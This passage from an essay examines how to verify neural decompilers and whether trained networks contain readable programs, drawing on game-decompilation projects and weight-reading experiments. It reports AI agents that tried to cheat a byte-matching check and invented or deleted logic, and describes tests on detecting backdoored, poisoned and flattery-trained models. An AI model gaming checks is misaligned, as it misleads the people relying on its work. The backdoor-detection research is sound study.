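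Labels for binaries don't describe every step either. Where the source code has `n / 10`, the binary multiplies and shifts, and analysts are happy to recover the division. They can accept it because a correct compiler guarantees that both give the same result for every `n`. Training a neural network gives no such guarantee for inputs outside the training examples.

### Where better labels might come from

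Atkinson points out that if researchers already knew the right label for a trained network, they would not need a model to predict it. But a slow method could still label small networks, and a model could learn to do the same job faster. One candidate for the slow method is Huang and colleagues' pipeline, whose labels would describe what the networks do because it starts from the weights. However, the model's training examples would all be small networks that the pipeline can already decompile, so it might fail on the networks where people need it most.

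Researchers could also discard clearly false labels. After training networks on short strings, they could test them on much longer ones and keep only the networks whose outputs still match the program's. This would remove most of the networks that memorized their answers, but not those that learned a different method from the program's.

*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) gets exact labels by restricting the network. Gradient descent trains the weights under constraints that make each setting correspond to a readable program, and a fixed procedure then converts the trained network into Python. Because this procedure produces a correct program for every such network, none of them needs a neural decompiler. As training data for decompiling ordinary networks, these examples have the same weakness as Tracr's, because the restrictions prevent overlapping features.

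Systems that turn descriptions into weights offer far more data. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) trained a compiler that turns a plain-English description, such as "classify if this is urgent", into an adapter, a set of small matrices that adjust the weights of a fixed language model. They trained it on ten million examples written by GPT-5.2. With these adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave exactly the expected answer on 74 percent of test inputs, compared with 10 percent without them. A decompiler would do the reverse, reading an adapter and writing the description.

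These pairs would be a poor basis for network decompilation. The description specifies what the function should do but not how, and the adapter often fails to do it. Much of the program is outside the adapter, since the language model also receives a rewritten version of the description as text. The adapters are also unusually uniform. Each contains about 38.5 million numbers, but the compiler builds every adapter by mixing the same set of matrices, so about 25,000 mixing coefficients determine all of those numbers. A model could learn to read those coefficients without learning anything about other weights.

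*Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) removes part of this last objection. Its compiler starts from one of these ready-made adapters and then trains it by gradient descent on examples that larger models write to fit the description. On a set of difficult tasks, this raised the share of correct answers from 22 to 84 percent. Each adapter takes about a minute, so a single fast GPU could produce 100,000 descriptions paired with trained weights in about two months.

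Those pairs would be a large-scale version of the thought experiment, with a description in place of the program. A model trained on them might learn to tell what someone had adapted a language model to do, which would help an auditor who finds an undocumented adapter. Its training data would not include examples of how an adapter produces the change.

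## How to tell whether a decompilation is right

Decompiled code can compile, read well and still be wrong. Researchers check it against several standards, listed here from strictest to loosest:

| Standard | What the code must do | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | Compile to exactly the original machine code | Names, comments, readability |
| Generated inputs | Behave like the original on many automatically chosen inputs | Behavior on inputs outside the sample |
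| Fixed tests | Give the right answers on a short list of inputs supplied with a benchmark | Behavior on any other input |
| Compiling | Get past a compiler | Everything the code computes |

Abusabha and Hwang describe Decompetition, a system whose developers call a decompilation perfect when the recovered source compiles to the same bytes as the original binary. Nobody then needs to test its behavior, because the processor would execute the same instructions. But this standard rejects some correct code, since swapping two unrelated assignments, for example, can reorder the instructions without changing any result. The check also requires the original compiler and settings. And because different source programs can compile to the same bytes, source that passes the check may still differ from the original.

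Compiling is weak evidence that a decompilation is right. Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries*, trained models to decompile programs written in Dart, a language for phone and web apps. Only 21 to 23 percent of the candidate decompilations that compiled passed their tests. In this experiment, compiling mainly showed that a function had the right name, argument types and return type.

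Most published scores for neural decompilers come from fixed tests, and these scores depend heavily on which tests the researchers choose. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026), which introduced AutoDecompiler, compares general-purpose models with and without a coding agent. The agent Codex raised GPT-5.6's score from 60 to 66 percent on HumanEval but lowered it from 56 to 52 percent on MBPP, a similar benchmark.

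A model can also pass a test without getting much information from the binary, since a function name like `is_prime` may be enough for it to write the function from memory. When Abualazm and colleagues gave a model descriptive function names and similar clues along with the machine code, it solved 42 of 154 tasks, compared with 7 without those clues.

### Rebuilding games byte for byte

Video game fans apply the strictest standard most often. They rebuild the source code of old games to run them on new machines, modify them or find glitches, and many aim for identical bytes, which they call a match. Chris Lewis, a hobbyist quoted in Willison (2025), explains that the rebuilt C must reproduce even the original choice of registers and order of instructions. According to gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, the community has fully matched Super Mario 64 and The Legend of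 Zelda: Ocarina of Time.

Matching used to be very slow, but it suits AI agents because a script can check whether a function matches, so an agent can try repeatedly without anyone grading its attempts. Lewis describes such a loop for the 1999 game Snowboard Kids 2 in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*. A script picks the function that looks easiest and hands it to Claude, which is supposed to give up after ten attempts without progress. If Claude finds a match, it rebuilds the whole game and compares its checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if any byte does, with the original's. The loop could run unattended for more than eight hours, and Lewis made more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months.

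By October 2026, this kind of work had become much faster. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* reports that projects to decompile GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo had all reached major milestones within a few weeks. It attributes this to the exact check, better tools, and the five or six years of work volunteers had already put into many of these games. That same month, decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists tracked their progress, announced it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator, who wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. The administrator blamed AI for breaking the community, partly because people were taking unfinished projects and completing them with AI instead of contributing.

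Without an exact check, a decompilation can run and be readable but still be wrong. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, used three AI agents to decompile a first-person shooter and a fourth to review their work. After a month they had decompiled about 80 percent of the game. The decompiled game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was very readable, but the agents had used incorrect types and structure layouts, invented some logic, and removed other logic that they considered unnecessary. The reviewer missed many of these errors because it accepted the explanations in the other agents' comments without checking them against the original game.

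Heumann then added an automatic check that compared each function with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the check. By October, 99 percent of the game's functions were present, and 83 percent matched the original byte for byte. Some of the unmatched functions may still behave correctly, but the byte check cannot show which ones.

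Matching also doesn't make code readable. Lewis found that Claude's matches often used gotos and awkward temporary variables, and thinks an ugly match is hardly more useful than the original assembly for understanding a game.

### Testing on generated inputs

*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) introduces Decompile-Diverge, a test for the second standard. It starts from a C function whose source is available and automatically writes a driver, a small program that turns a file of bytes into arguments and calls the function. A fuzzer then generates inputs by altering earlier ones and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. The inputs are generated before any decompiler's output is tested, so they are the same for every decompiler.

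The decompiled function then replaces the original and runs on those inputs. Decompile-Diverge checks for crashes and endless loops, and compares the return value, the program's global variables and the bytes written to the function's output buffers. A function counts as matched if it agrees with the original on every input, and as diverged if it disagrees on any.

Liu, Raff and Micinski tested eight systems. LLM4Decompile, SK2Decompile, Idioms and DeGPT rewrite a conventional decompiler's output, while Nova, SLaDe and AutoDecompiler start from assembly. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, did both, which makes nine configurations. The researchers ran DeGPT with a newer language model than its developers had used.

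On existing benchmarks, 12,133 decompiled functions passed every fixed test, but 4.9 percent of them diverged from the original on the generated inputs. More than three quarters of these divergences were wrong results without a crash. Nova on HumanEval had the highest divergence rate, at 13 percent. The 12,133 passes seem to include plain output from Ghidra and Hex-Rays, which diverged less often, because the paper's tables imply that the neural systems account for only about 9,600 of them. The average rate for the neural systems alone is probably between 5 and 6 percent.

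The differences were larger on 291 functions from real libraries on GitHub:

| System | Input | Compiled | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | Binary | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra output | 90% | 62% |
| DeGPT | Ghidra output | 74% | 69% |
| Hex-Rays | Binary | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays output | 80% | 71% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays output | 41% | 32% |
| Idioms | Hex-Rays output | 2% | 1% |
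| GLM-5.2 | Assembly | 41% | 28% |
| Nova | Assembly | 11% | 3% |
| AutoDecompiler | Assembly | 7% | 2% |
| SLaDe | Assembly | 0% | 0% |

When Ghidra's output compiled, it was nearly always right. LLM4Decompile made more of the functions compile but changed what many of them did. It produced correct versions of 42 functions that Ghidra had failed on, but failed on 77 that Ghidra had got right. The two columns of percentages therefore rank the tools in opposite order.

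Liu, Raff and Micinski also tested 287 functions with publicly known security flaws. Some inputs crash the original function, which is how an analyst might discover the flaw. LLM4Decompile's code compiled for 183 of these functions, but in 25 cases the crash had disappeared. An analyst testing that code would wrongly conclude that the function was safe. This never happened with Ghidra's own output, though it compiled for only 30 percent of the functions.

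The generated inputs reached about 90 percent of the lines in the GitHub functions, so a decompiled function that matched the original on those inputs could still be wrong. The study left out the leading commercial models, which may preserve behavior better. GLM-5.2 lost much less accuracy than LLM4Decompile when rewriting a conventional decompiler's output.

### Ten tests that miss a mistake

One function in ExeBench, `decode6`, converts an index into a position on a grid. It divides the grid into vertical bands six columns wide, and the last band takes whatever columns are left. Without its declarations, and with comments added, the original is:

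```c
maxcol = (width - 4) / 6;
col = v / (height * 6);          /* which band v is in */
if (col >= maxcol) {
    col = maxcol;
    D = width - maxcol * 6;      /* width of the last band */
} else
    D = 6;
w = v - col * height * 6;        /* position within the band */
*x = col * 6 + w % D;
*y = height - 1 - w / D;
```

SK2Decompile's version, with the arguments renamed to match, is:

```c
r = 6;
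k = v / (height * r);
l = (width - 4) / r;
if (k >= l) {
    k = l;
    r = width - l * r;           /* overwrites the 6 */
}
*x = (v - k * height * r) % r + k * r;
*y = height - 1 - (v - k * height * r) / r;
```

The original uses the number 6 for the spacing between bands and `D` for the width of the current band. SK2Decompile merged them into one variable, `r`. This makes no difference until the index falls in the last band. Take a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, with index 100:

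| Step | Original | SK2Decompile |
|---|---|---|
| Band | 2 | 2 |
| Width of the last band | 4 | 4 |
| Position within the band | 100 − 2 × 8 × 6 = 4 | 100 − 2 × 8 × 4 = 36 |
| *x* | 2 × 6 + 0 = 12 | 2 × 4 + 0 = 8 |
| *y* | 7 − 4/4 = 6 | 7 − 36/4 = −2 |

The second answer isn't on the grid. SK2Decompile's code still passes all ten of ExeBench's tests, because none of them reaches the last band. On 100 generated inputs, it agrees with the original on 70.

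LLM4Decompile also passes the ten tests, but agrees on only 66 of the generated inputs. It replaced `col >= maxcol` with a comparison between the index and `maxcol * height * 6`. The two conditions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but the product can be too large for a 64-bit number. With index 0, width 10^10 and height 10^9, the product should be about 10^19, but it overflows and becomes negative. The function therefore puts index 0 in the last band and returns a *y* of about −2 × 10^18 instead of about 10^9.

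The code from Ghidra and Hex-Rays gives the same results as the original on all 100 inputs. LLM4Decompile's mistake matters less than SK2Decompile's for everyday use, since nobody is likely to need a grid ten billion columns wide. But an attacker can choose extreme inputs, so a security analyst would care about both mistakes.

### Visible gaps and plausible inventions

Conventional decompilers mark what they have failed to work out. Ghidra writes `undefined4` for a four-byte value of unknown type and a name beginning with `DAT_` for data it cannot identify. Hex-Rays may write `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, which means "the four bytes that start 40 bytes after address `a1`". The expression is ugly but accurate, and it shows that the structure at `a1` is unknown.

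To turn that expression into normal C, a language model has to choose a name and type for the field, and the binary may contain neither. Apart from DeGPT, the systems that rewrite decompiled code removed 40 to 98 percent of these placeholders. Their replacements often looked no different from the parts they had got right.

Liu, Raff and Micinski searched the output for fields, types and function calls that appeared in neither the original source nor the conventional decompiler's output. Among GitHub functions that compiled, 53 percent of those with such additions diverged, compared with 20 percent of those without. Difficult functions might be more prone to both additions and mistakes, although the gap remained among functions of similar length. In a sample checked by hand, only 12 percent of the additions were complete fabrications. Most were substitutes for something real, such as a standard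 library function in place of the project's own.

DeGPT, which edits the decompiler's output in place, removed only 16 percent of the placeholders. Its output diverged on 5 percent of the GitHub functions, compared with 28 percent for LLM4Decompile, but was less likely to compile. Most benchmarks lower a decompiler's score when a placeholder stops its code from compiling, but they may not penalize a wrong guess that compiles.

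### Unexplained parts of a network's program

D-RASP programs can also contain visible gaps. Some programs, such as the one for sorting, include learned matrices and functions that Huang and colleagues could not replace with a simple operation. As with `undefined4`, a reader can see that nobody has reduced these parts to a simple rule.

An unexplained matrix has one advantage over `undefined4`. The program still runs with it in place and can preserve the network's behavior, at least approximately, while people try to understand the matrix.

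Guesses are harder to spot. Suppose a learned matrix mostly selects equal values but also gives a little weight to certain unequal pairs. Replacing it with `k==q` removes those exceptions and makes the program look exact. Pruning is even harder to detect, because a connection that mattered only on rare inputs is missing from the final program. Huang and colleagues check these changes by measuring match accuracy, which could easily miss a rare exception. It would help if a published program listed each replacement and the inputs on which it changed the answer.

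The same principle could apply to larger models. A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a network's activations perfectly, and a program based on its features could include the reconstruction error as a separate, unexplained term. A language model writing the program could copy any matrix it could not explain instead of inventing a rule for it.

### Why 90 percent means something different for networks

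Huang and colleagues say they chose their threshold for success, 90 percent match accuracy on random inputs, "based on common sense". This is a share of inputs to one network, so it isn't directly comparable with LLM4Decompile's 62 percent on GitHub functions, which is a share of functions and excludes any function with even one wrong answer.

By the measure used for D-RASP programs, SK2Decompile's version of `decode6` has a match accuracy of 70 percent. Decompile-Diverge used an average of 74 random inputs for each function with a security flaw. If a D-RASP program had to agree with its network on all of 74 random inputs, a program with 90 percent match accuracy would pass about once in 2,400 attempts. The three-line program for the most frequent letter, which matched the one-layer network on 99 percent of inputs, would pass about half the time.

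The D-RASP measure is stricter in another way, because every scored position in the output must agree. If an output has 50 tokens and mistakes are independent, a program that gets 99.8 percent of tokens right will match the network on only about 90 percent of inputs. But the measure compares only the top choice at each position, so a program can be far more or less confident than the network and still match.

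The result also depends on which inputs the researchers sample. Huang and colleagues tried requiring programs to match the network only at training lengths. They could then decompile some networks that had failed the usual test on longer inputs, but those programs might not match the networks at other lengths. ExeBench's tests for `decode6` have the same weakness, because their arguments never exceed 124.

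A fuzzer would be less helpful for networks. It finds unusual inputs by looking for ones that make the program run code earlier inputs didn't reach, but a standard transformer has no branches like the untested one in `decode6`.

The strictest software standard has no equivalent for neural networks, because no compiler turns a D-RASP program back into the weights it came from. Tracr compiles RASP programs into weights, but they look nothing like trained ones. Retraining the network from the same random start might reproduce its weights, but this would not test the program, which plays no part in training. Comparing weights would also reject a correct program if the recompiled network differed only in the order of its neurons.

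The closest substitute is Huang and colleagues' conditional proof that their initial translation is exact, which no longer applies after pruning.

AI agents will therefore probably find networks harder to decompile reliably than games. An agent that had to reach 90 percent match accuracy with a short program could write the obvious solution to the task without looking at the weights. For a network that adds numbers modulo 59, it could submit `(a + b) % 59`. The agents in Heumann's project could not pass a byte check that way, because a different method would normally compile to different bytes.

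### What can be checked inside a network

In other respects, networks are easier to test than programs. Any sequence of tokens up to the maximum length is a valid input, and a transformer always finishes in a fixed number of steps. Testing a network doesn't require writing a driver for each function, as Decompile-Diverge does, or leaving out functions whose arguments are too complicated to generate. For a small enough task, one can test every input.

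Researchers can also compare the intermediate steps by checking whether each variable in a program corresponds to something in the network's activations. For modular addition, this could show that `(a + b) % 59` is the wrong method, because nothing in the program corresponds to the network's circles.

Measuring activations is not enough, because a network may represent something that it never uses. So researchers also change the activations. In the copying program, `a1` holds the token before each position. Changing `a1` at one position from 23 to 14 may make the program copy a different number next. Making the matching change inside the network should have the same effect. If it doesn't, either the program doesn't match how the network copies or the researcher has changed the wrong activations.

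An analyst can do something similar to a binary by pausing it in a debugger and changing a value in memory. This is unnecessary for a whole function if the decompiled code compiles to identical bytes. For networks, such changes are the main way to test a program's steps, though they can still leave more than one answer, as they did for Méloux and colleagues' XOR network.

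## Whether a trained network contains a program at all

Matching a program's variables to a network's activations makes sense only if the network works in steps that a program could express. One objection is that it doesn't, because decompilation recovers something that someone wrote, and nobody wrote a program for a trained network. On this view, the network contains no program to recover, and any program that decompilation produces is a new invention.

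### The objection, premise by premise

Even software can be decompiled when no source code ever existed. Suppose a programmer had typed the fifty bytes of `fib` by hand and never written the function in C. The decompiler dcc would still print the same C code, because its only input is the bytes. That code would be just as useful, since a decompiler is meant to produce readable code that behaves the same as the bytes it was given.

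The second premise is true. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah writes that software goes from a plan to source code to a binary, while training turns an objective directly into weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". He still describes his field's goal as turning weights into something like source code.

The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* replies to the objection by calling learning a compiler whose source is data, a source that never existed as text. The comparison is loose, because C code states a method and training data does not. A million sorted lists don't specify how to sort. The essay is more convincing when it separates being unable to write a network's weights from being unable to understand them. (It also says that nothing suggests anyone will ever write weights by hand, but people and language models have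 both done so for small networks.)

The lack of source code doesn't prove that a network contains no program, but it does make a decompiler's failure harder to interpret. If a decompiler fails on a binary compiled from C, the decompiler must be at fault, because a readable version exists. Failure on a network could mean either that the tool is poor or that there is nothing readable to find.

### Three claims in one question

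Asking whether a network "contains a program" runs together three claims: that someone wrote a program first, that some short program gives the same answers, and that the network reaches its answers in the way that program does. They can come apart:

| Case | Someone wrote a program first | A short program gives the same answers | The short program's method is the one in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fib`, compiled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
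| Breakout network written by an AI model | Yes, at least as a plan | Yes | Yes |
| Network trained to find the most frequent letter | No | Yes, nearly always | Yes, as far as pruning can show |
| Network trained to add modulo 59 | No | Yes, `(a + b) % 59` | No, it uses angles |

The word "short" is essential because every network's weights, together with a few lines of matrix multiplication, are already a program.

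Decompilation depends on the claims in the last two columns, and the objection is only to the claim in the first. How often those last two claims hold for trained networks is an empirical question. The clearest evidence comes from networks whose origin is known, because one can compare what a reader recovers with what was put into them.

### Eight experiments at MIT

On 2 November 2026, four researchers at MIT published a blog post about GPT-6 Astra, a leading language model from OpenAI. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that Astra could read, repair and write the weights of neural networks, and predicted that language models would soon optimize weights directly. They released complete logs of eight experiments:

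| Task for Astra | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | The weights | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | The weights | 3 of 3 right |
| Name the language a small text model learned | 7.2 million | Python | Right for all 3 models |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | The weights and one recorded failure | Success rose from 0 to 100% |
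| Write networks for three arcade games | 20,000 | A description of each game and its code | Beat a fully trained network in one game |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 runs of the network | Beat a trained network of the same size |
| Pick out a model trained to flatter | 270 million | Python, then also attention patterns | 0 of 4, then 3 of 3 |
| Improve a small language model at math | 800 million | Python and up to 50 runs of the model | Test score rose from 7.9 to 48.1% |

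Critics replied within days. Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that the summary made very different methods look like one ability. Astra relied entirely or almost entirely on the raw numbers only for the game players, the image generators and the car. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python programs to do the analysis, as a human engineer would.

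In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorted the experiments by the strength of their evidence. The car repair held up in 1,024 test episodes, though it was one edit to one network. Guessing would correctly choose between a flattering model and an ordinary one three times out of three with a probability of one in eight. For the text models, Astra's best result was finding exactly the heads that copy earlier text, but it used a method Elhage and colleagues had published years before. According to Maier, the written networks show that Astra can turn a hand-designed algorithm into weights, which is a different skill from understanding weights that training produced.

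### Reading back a program that someone wrote

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating and extending the work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they report that Astra's networks for Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307 points, compared with 517 in the original post. The MIT team's own trained network scored only 25, but it was a weak baseline, since well-tuned training can reach about 680 on a similar version of the game. To rule out memorization, the Turing team asked for networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that they had invented for the test. Those networks averaged 515, while Astra's network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

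Language models learned to write game-playing strategies as Python programs before they could write them as network weights. Claude Opus 5 wrote a Python program that scored 580 points in Breakout, but the network it wrote scored about 31. Astra's networks score half to two thirds as much as its programs. These results fit Maier's interpretation that the model first designs a program and then compiles it into weights.

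The finished network is sparse, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero and only six of the 32 neurons in its first layer in use. The two models that decompiled it into Python both described two neurons that register the ball's direction, four that work out where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls, and a second layer that steers the paddle there. This matches the design notes Astra wrote along with the weights. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

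The models also decompiled networks that had scored only 14 points and 1 point at Breakout, and reproduced those networks' mistakes in every state tested, so they were not simply writing a good Breakout player. Without any information about the game, they still recovered programs with the right outputs and identified the inputs as a 10 by 10 grid.

This result shows that weights can hold a program in a form that a reader can recover. But trained weights are much smaller. Astra's nonzero weights have a typical size of 10 and go up to 1,000, while those of a network trained on the same game have a typical size of 0.08. Size matters when a neuron squashes its total input into the range from −1 to 1. If the total is 1,000, the neuron outputs 1, and it would still output 1 at 500, so it acts as a switch that a decompiler can write as an `if`. If the total is 0.08, the output is about 0.08 and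 changes with every small contribution from every other input, so the neuron has no obvious translation into a rule.

The replication does not report the most direct test, which would be to have the same models decompile a trained Breakout network under the same conditions.

### A task without an obvious program

Breakout suits programmers because a few rules are enough to play it well. Recognizing handwritten digits is different, since nobody can say exactly which arrangements of ink make a 9. The Turing researchers asked Astra to write the weights of a digit recognizer in a single reply, without seeing any images:

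| Digit recognizer | Correct on test images |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra, average of three | 50% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82% |
| Same network as Astra's, trained on 60,000 images | 97% |

Astra's networks check for ink in certain regions, strokes, bars and the insides of loops, then compare the results with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. They recognized 0s and 1s fairly well, but only about a fifth of the 9s.

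With feedback, a model can do much better. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write code that sets all 5,994 weights of a different kind of digit network. After each attempt, the model was told which digits the network had mistaken for which others on 10,000 training images. After 50 attempts, three such networks scored between 88 and 91 percent on new images. The model began with hand-drawn templates and detectors for lines and loops, much as engineers did in the 1990s. But it used 22 to 27 of its 50 attempts to take measurements from the images, and eventually rebuilt the final layer from those measurements.

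The comparison with average images suggests what a readable digit recognizer might look like. Its code takes a few lines, but it also needs ten average images of 784 pixels each, or 7,840 numbers. Those numbers are easy to understand when displayed as pictures, but no short formula produces them. Many ordinary programs have the same form. For example, a spelling checker consists of a little code and a long word list, and a decompiler only needs to print the word list as data.

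A digit network may contain a program even though there is no short rule for recognizing a 9, because the program could consist of a short procedure and a large table. The trained network in the experiment has about 26,500 weights, and the table for a program that matches it could be nearly as large. Whether anyone could read the table would depend on whether its entries mean anything.

### Reading networks that training produced

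In the MIT post, Astra named the game for four trained networks from their 17,253 weights. In the replication, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both did this without error, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. Both models were therefore using the weights, but they needed little understanding of what the networks computed to name the game.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that three lines of Python are enough to turn the first layer into a picture. The input has five channels, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each channel covers a 10 by 10 grid. This gives 500 inputs, each with 32 weights. Goedecke plotted the combined size of each input's weights as heatmaps. In Breakout, the agent's cells form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, the maze is visible.

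These pictures appear because of how gradient descent works. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \delta_i\, x_j$$

where $L$ is the error, $x_j$ is the input and $\delta_i$ measures how the error depends on neuron *i*. If no object of some kind ever enters a cell, $x_j$ is always 0 and the weight keeps its small starting value. The heatmap is thus mainly a record of where things were during training. The first layer also holds 16,000 of the 17,253 weights, so most of the file Astra read was this record.

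A much weaker model can often read it too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got three correct answers from a model running on a laptop, each after about an hour. In 132 attempts by the Turing researchers, the same model was right 38 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when the weights were shuffled.

To see whether Astra could go beyond the layout, the Turing researchers trained networks on three games they chose themselves. In one, moles appear in nine holes, and the player walks to a mole and hits it with the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and identified the game as Whac-A-Mole in all three runs. An earlier network with less training had used only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and the hitting action as one to avoid.

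In the second game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movement almost perfectly and noticed that the "up" action does nothing, but it missed that the ship fires the bullets and called the game Frogger each time. In the third, the player stays on the middle row and fires up or down. Astra worked this out in one run in three. In that run, it inferred from the network, with 64 percent confidence, that "up" and "down" had to do something other than move the player, because both had strong weights even though the player never left the row.

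Astra mostly missed how the games work, which a decompiled program would have to reproduce. These tests were harder than decompiling the written network because Astra had no Python and no description of the game, so its failure is weak evidence that the networks contain no program.

### A planted rule that no one found

Models with a planted fault give a clearer example of a reader missing something that is there. The Turing researchers trained small language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears in the input. The fault can be described in one line, and the researchers know that the models learned it from examples made for that purpose. Astra received the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text, could not run code, and had to say which was which.

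Astra was right in all ten runs when the poison was mixed in throughout training, and in seven of ten when it was added in extra training at the end. Random guessing would get seven or more right about one time in six. Astra never found the keyword. In the first group, it noticed that some very rare tokens had trained embeddings in only one of the models, and mistook these tokens for the trigger. Their embeddings had probably changed because the gibberish contained those tokens.

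The next test used adapters for a language model. In 23 of 32 cases, Astra picked out the adapter that made a model lie or run a scam. A score that high would happen by chance about one time in a hundred. But Astra could not describe what the adapter did. When the harmful adapter had a hidden trigger, Astra did no better than chance, and none of its 64 answers identified the trigger or the behavior.

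These models behave according to a short rule that someone chose, yet a strong reader could not find the rule in the weights. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to find. Better tools might change the outcome. The Turing researchers mention recent reports of agents succeeding at similar tasks, although on much smaller networks or with the help of Python.

### Is arithmetic one algorithm or many rules?

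Nobody knows in advance whether a large language model contains a program, but arithmetic is a good test because people know several short algorithms for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers small enough that each was a single token.

The researchers first looked for the parts of the model that matter. While the model processed a prompt whose answer is 158, they replaced the output of a single attention head or MLP layer with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the prediction moved from 158 towards 38. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. These parts accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance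 by their measure, and about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many neurons followed a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the answers in that range. Others responded when one of the two numbers fell within some range. An automatic test matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one such pattern.

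A model can produce the right sum without any single neuron identifying it. Suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results from 140 to 160, and a third promotes results that end in 8. The only result that all three promote is 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They tested the idea by switching off the neurons for one pattern at a time and comparing accuracy on prompts that did and didn't fit the pattern. They concluded that the combined heuristics explain most of the models' correct answers, and that the models neither follow a standard algorithm nor memorize each sum.

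This is strong evidence that the models don't subtract the way people learn to in school. It is weaker evidence against there being a program, since one can write the mechanism down, slightly simplified:

```python
scores = [0] * 1001                  # possible answers, 0 to 1000
for rule in rules:                   # thousands of entries
    strength = rule.activation(a, b)
    for answer in rule.answers:
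        scores[answer] += strength
return scores.index(max(scores))     # the best-supported answer
```

The code is short, but its table of rules is long, as with the digit images. (The sketch leaves out neurons that pass information to later layers instead of supporting answers directly.) The program `a - b` is much shorter, but it doesn't use the model's method. It would still match the model on every subtraction prompt in the study, because Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

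Whether a set of rules counts as one algorithm also depends on whether a formula generates the rules. In the small networks that learned modular addition, each neuron likewise supports many possible answers, but McCracken and colleagues described all the neurons with one scheme. Nobody has found such a scheme for the heuristics in large models. Earlier work had found wave-like number features in models given extra training on arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as one part of a more complicated mechanism.

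Later studies have found more structure around the heuristics. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reviews several. In one, models solving word problems first formed an abstract representation of the operation and then performed the operation. Another found a small set of attention connections that bring the numbers to the final position. The paper itself examines whether the same heuristic neurons handle arithmetic presented as symbols, word problems and code. If they do, they would resemble a subroutine that a program calls from several places.

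The evidence on whether trained networks contain programs is still mixed. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports separate rules for numbers and for units of measurement, while *Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports an internal frame for numbers that different operations share. Outside arithmetic, *Reading Made-Up Minds* describes a structure that programmers would recognize. In its experiment, models read that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. The models kept the color in a shared slot, and a separate part selected whether to answer for Anna or for the real world. Changing only that selector switched the answer.

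One plausible reading is that language models use a fairly orderly procedure to recognize the arithmetic operation and move the numbers, then apply a large collection of rules to produce the result. A decompiler could express the first part as code but would have to print most of the second as a table. However, the four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied are old and far weaker at mathematics than today's best models, which may work differently.

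### What the failures of D-RASP show

Huang and colleagues mostly failed to extract short D-RASP programs from networks that gave wrong answers on inputs longer than those in training. They suggest that these networks rely on "more entangled, non-program-like mechanisms". If so, the objection that a trained network contains no program would hold for only some networks, depending on what each had learned.

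But their method can fail for other reasons, such as when a network doesn't meet its condition on layer normalization. This happened even with five networks that did generalize. Huang and colleagues found that networks that generalize tend to meet the condition. If other networks meet it less often, the method would fail on them before it had looked for a short program.

The pass mark also matters, because it covers inputs longer than any in training as well as those of ordinary length. A network's mistakes on the longer inputs may follow no simple rule, even if its method at ordinary lengths does. This could be why some of the failed networks passed a test limited to ordinary lengths. The small library of primitives is a less likely cause of the failures, since a matrix that fits no primitive stays in the program.

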